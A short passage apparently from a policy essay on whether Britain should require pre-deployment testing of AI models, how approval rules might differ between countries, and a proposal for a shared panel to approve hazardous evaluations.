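Only a regulator could compel an unwilling company to submit its plans. In August Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The debate is about whether developers must have their models tested before release, not whether anyone must approve the tests. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* warns that companies could face a patchwork of national testing regimes. Approval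 rules could also vary by country, so a test using servers in three countries might need three approvals unless the governments recognised one another's decisions.

A shared panel looks like the best place to begin, because it could start work without a new law and would not leave each evaluator to judge itself. Developers could enforce its decisions by refusing to supply unfiltered models for any hazardous test it had not approved. The panel would cover developers' own tests, including the kind that led to the attack on Hugging Face, only if developers agreed to submit them or a government required it.
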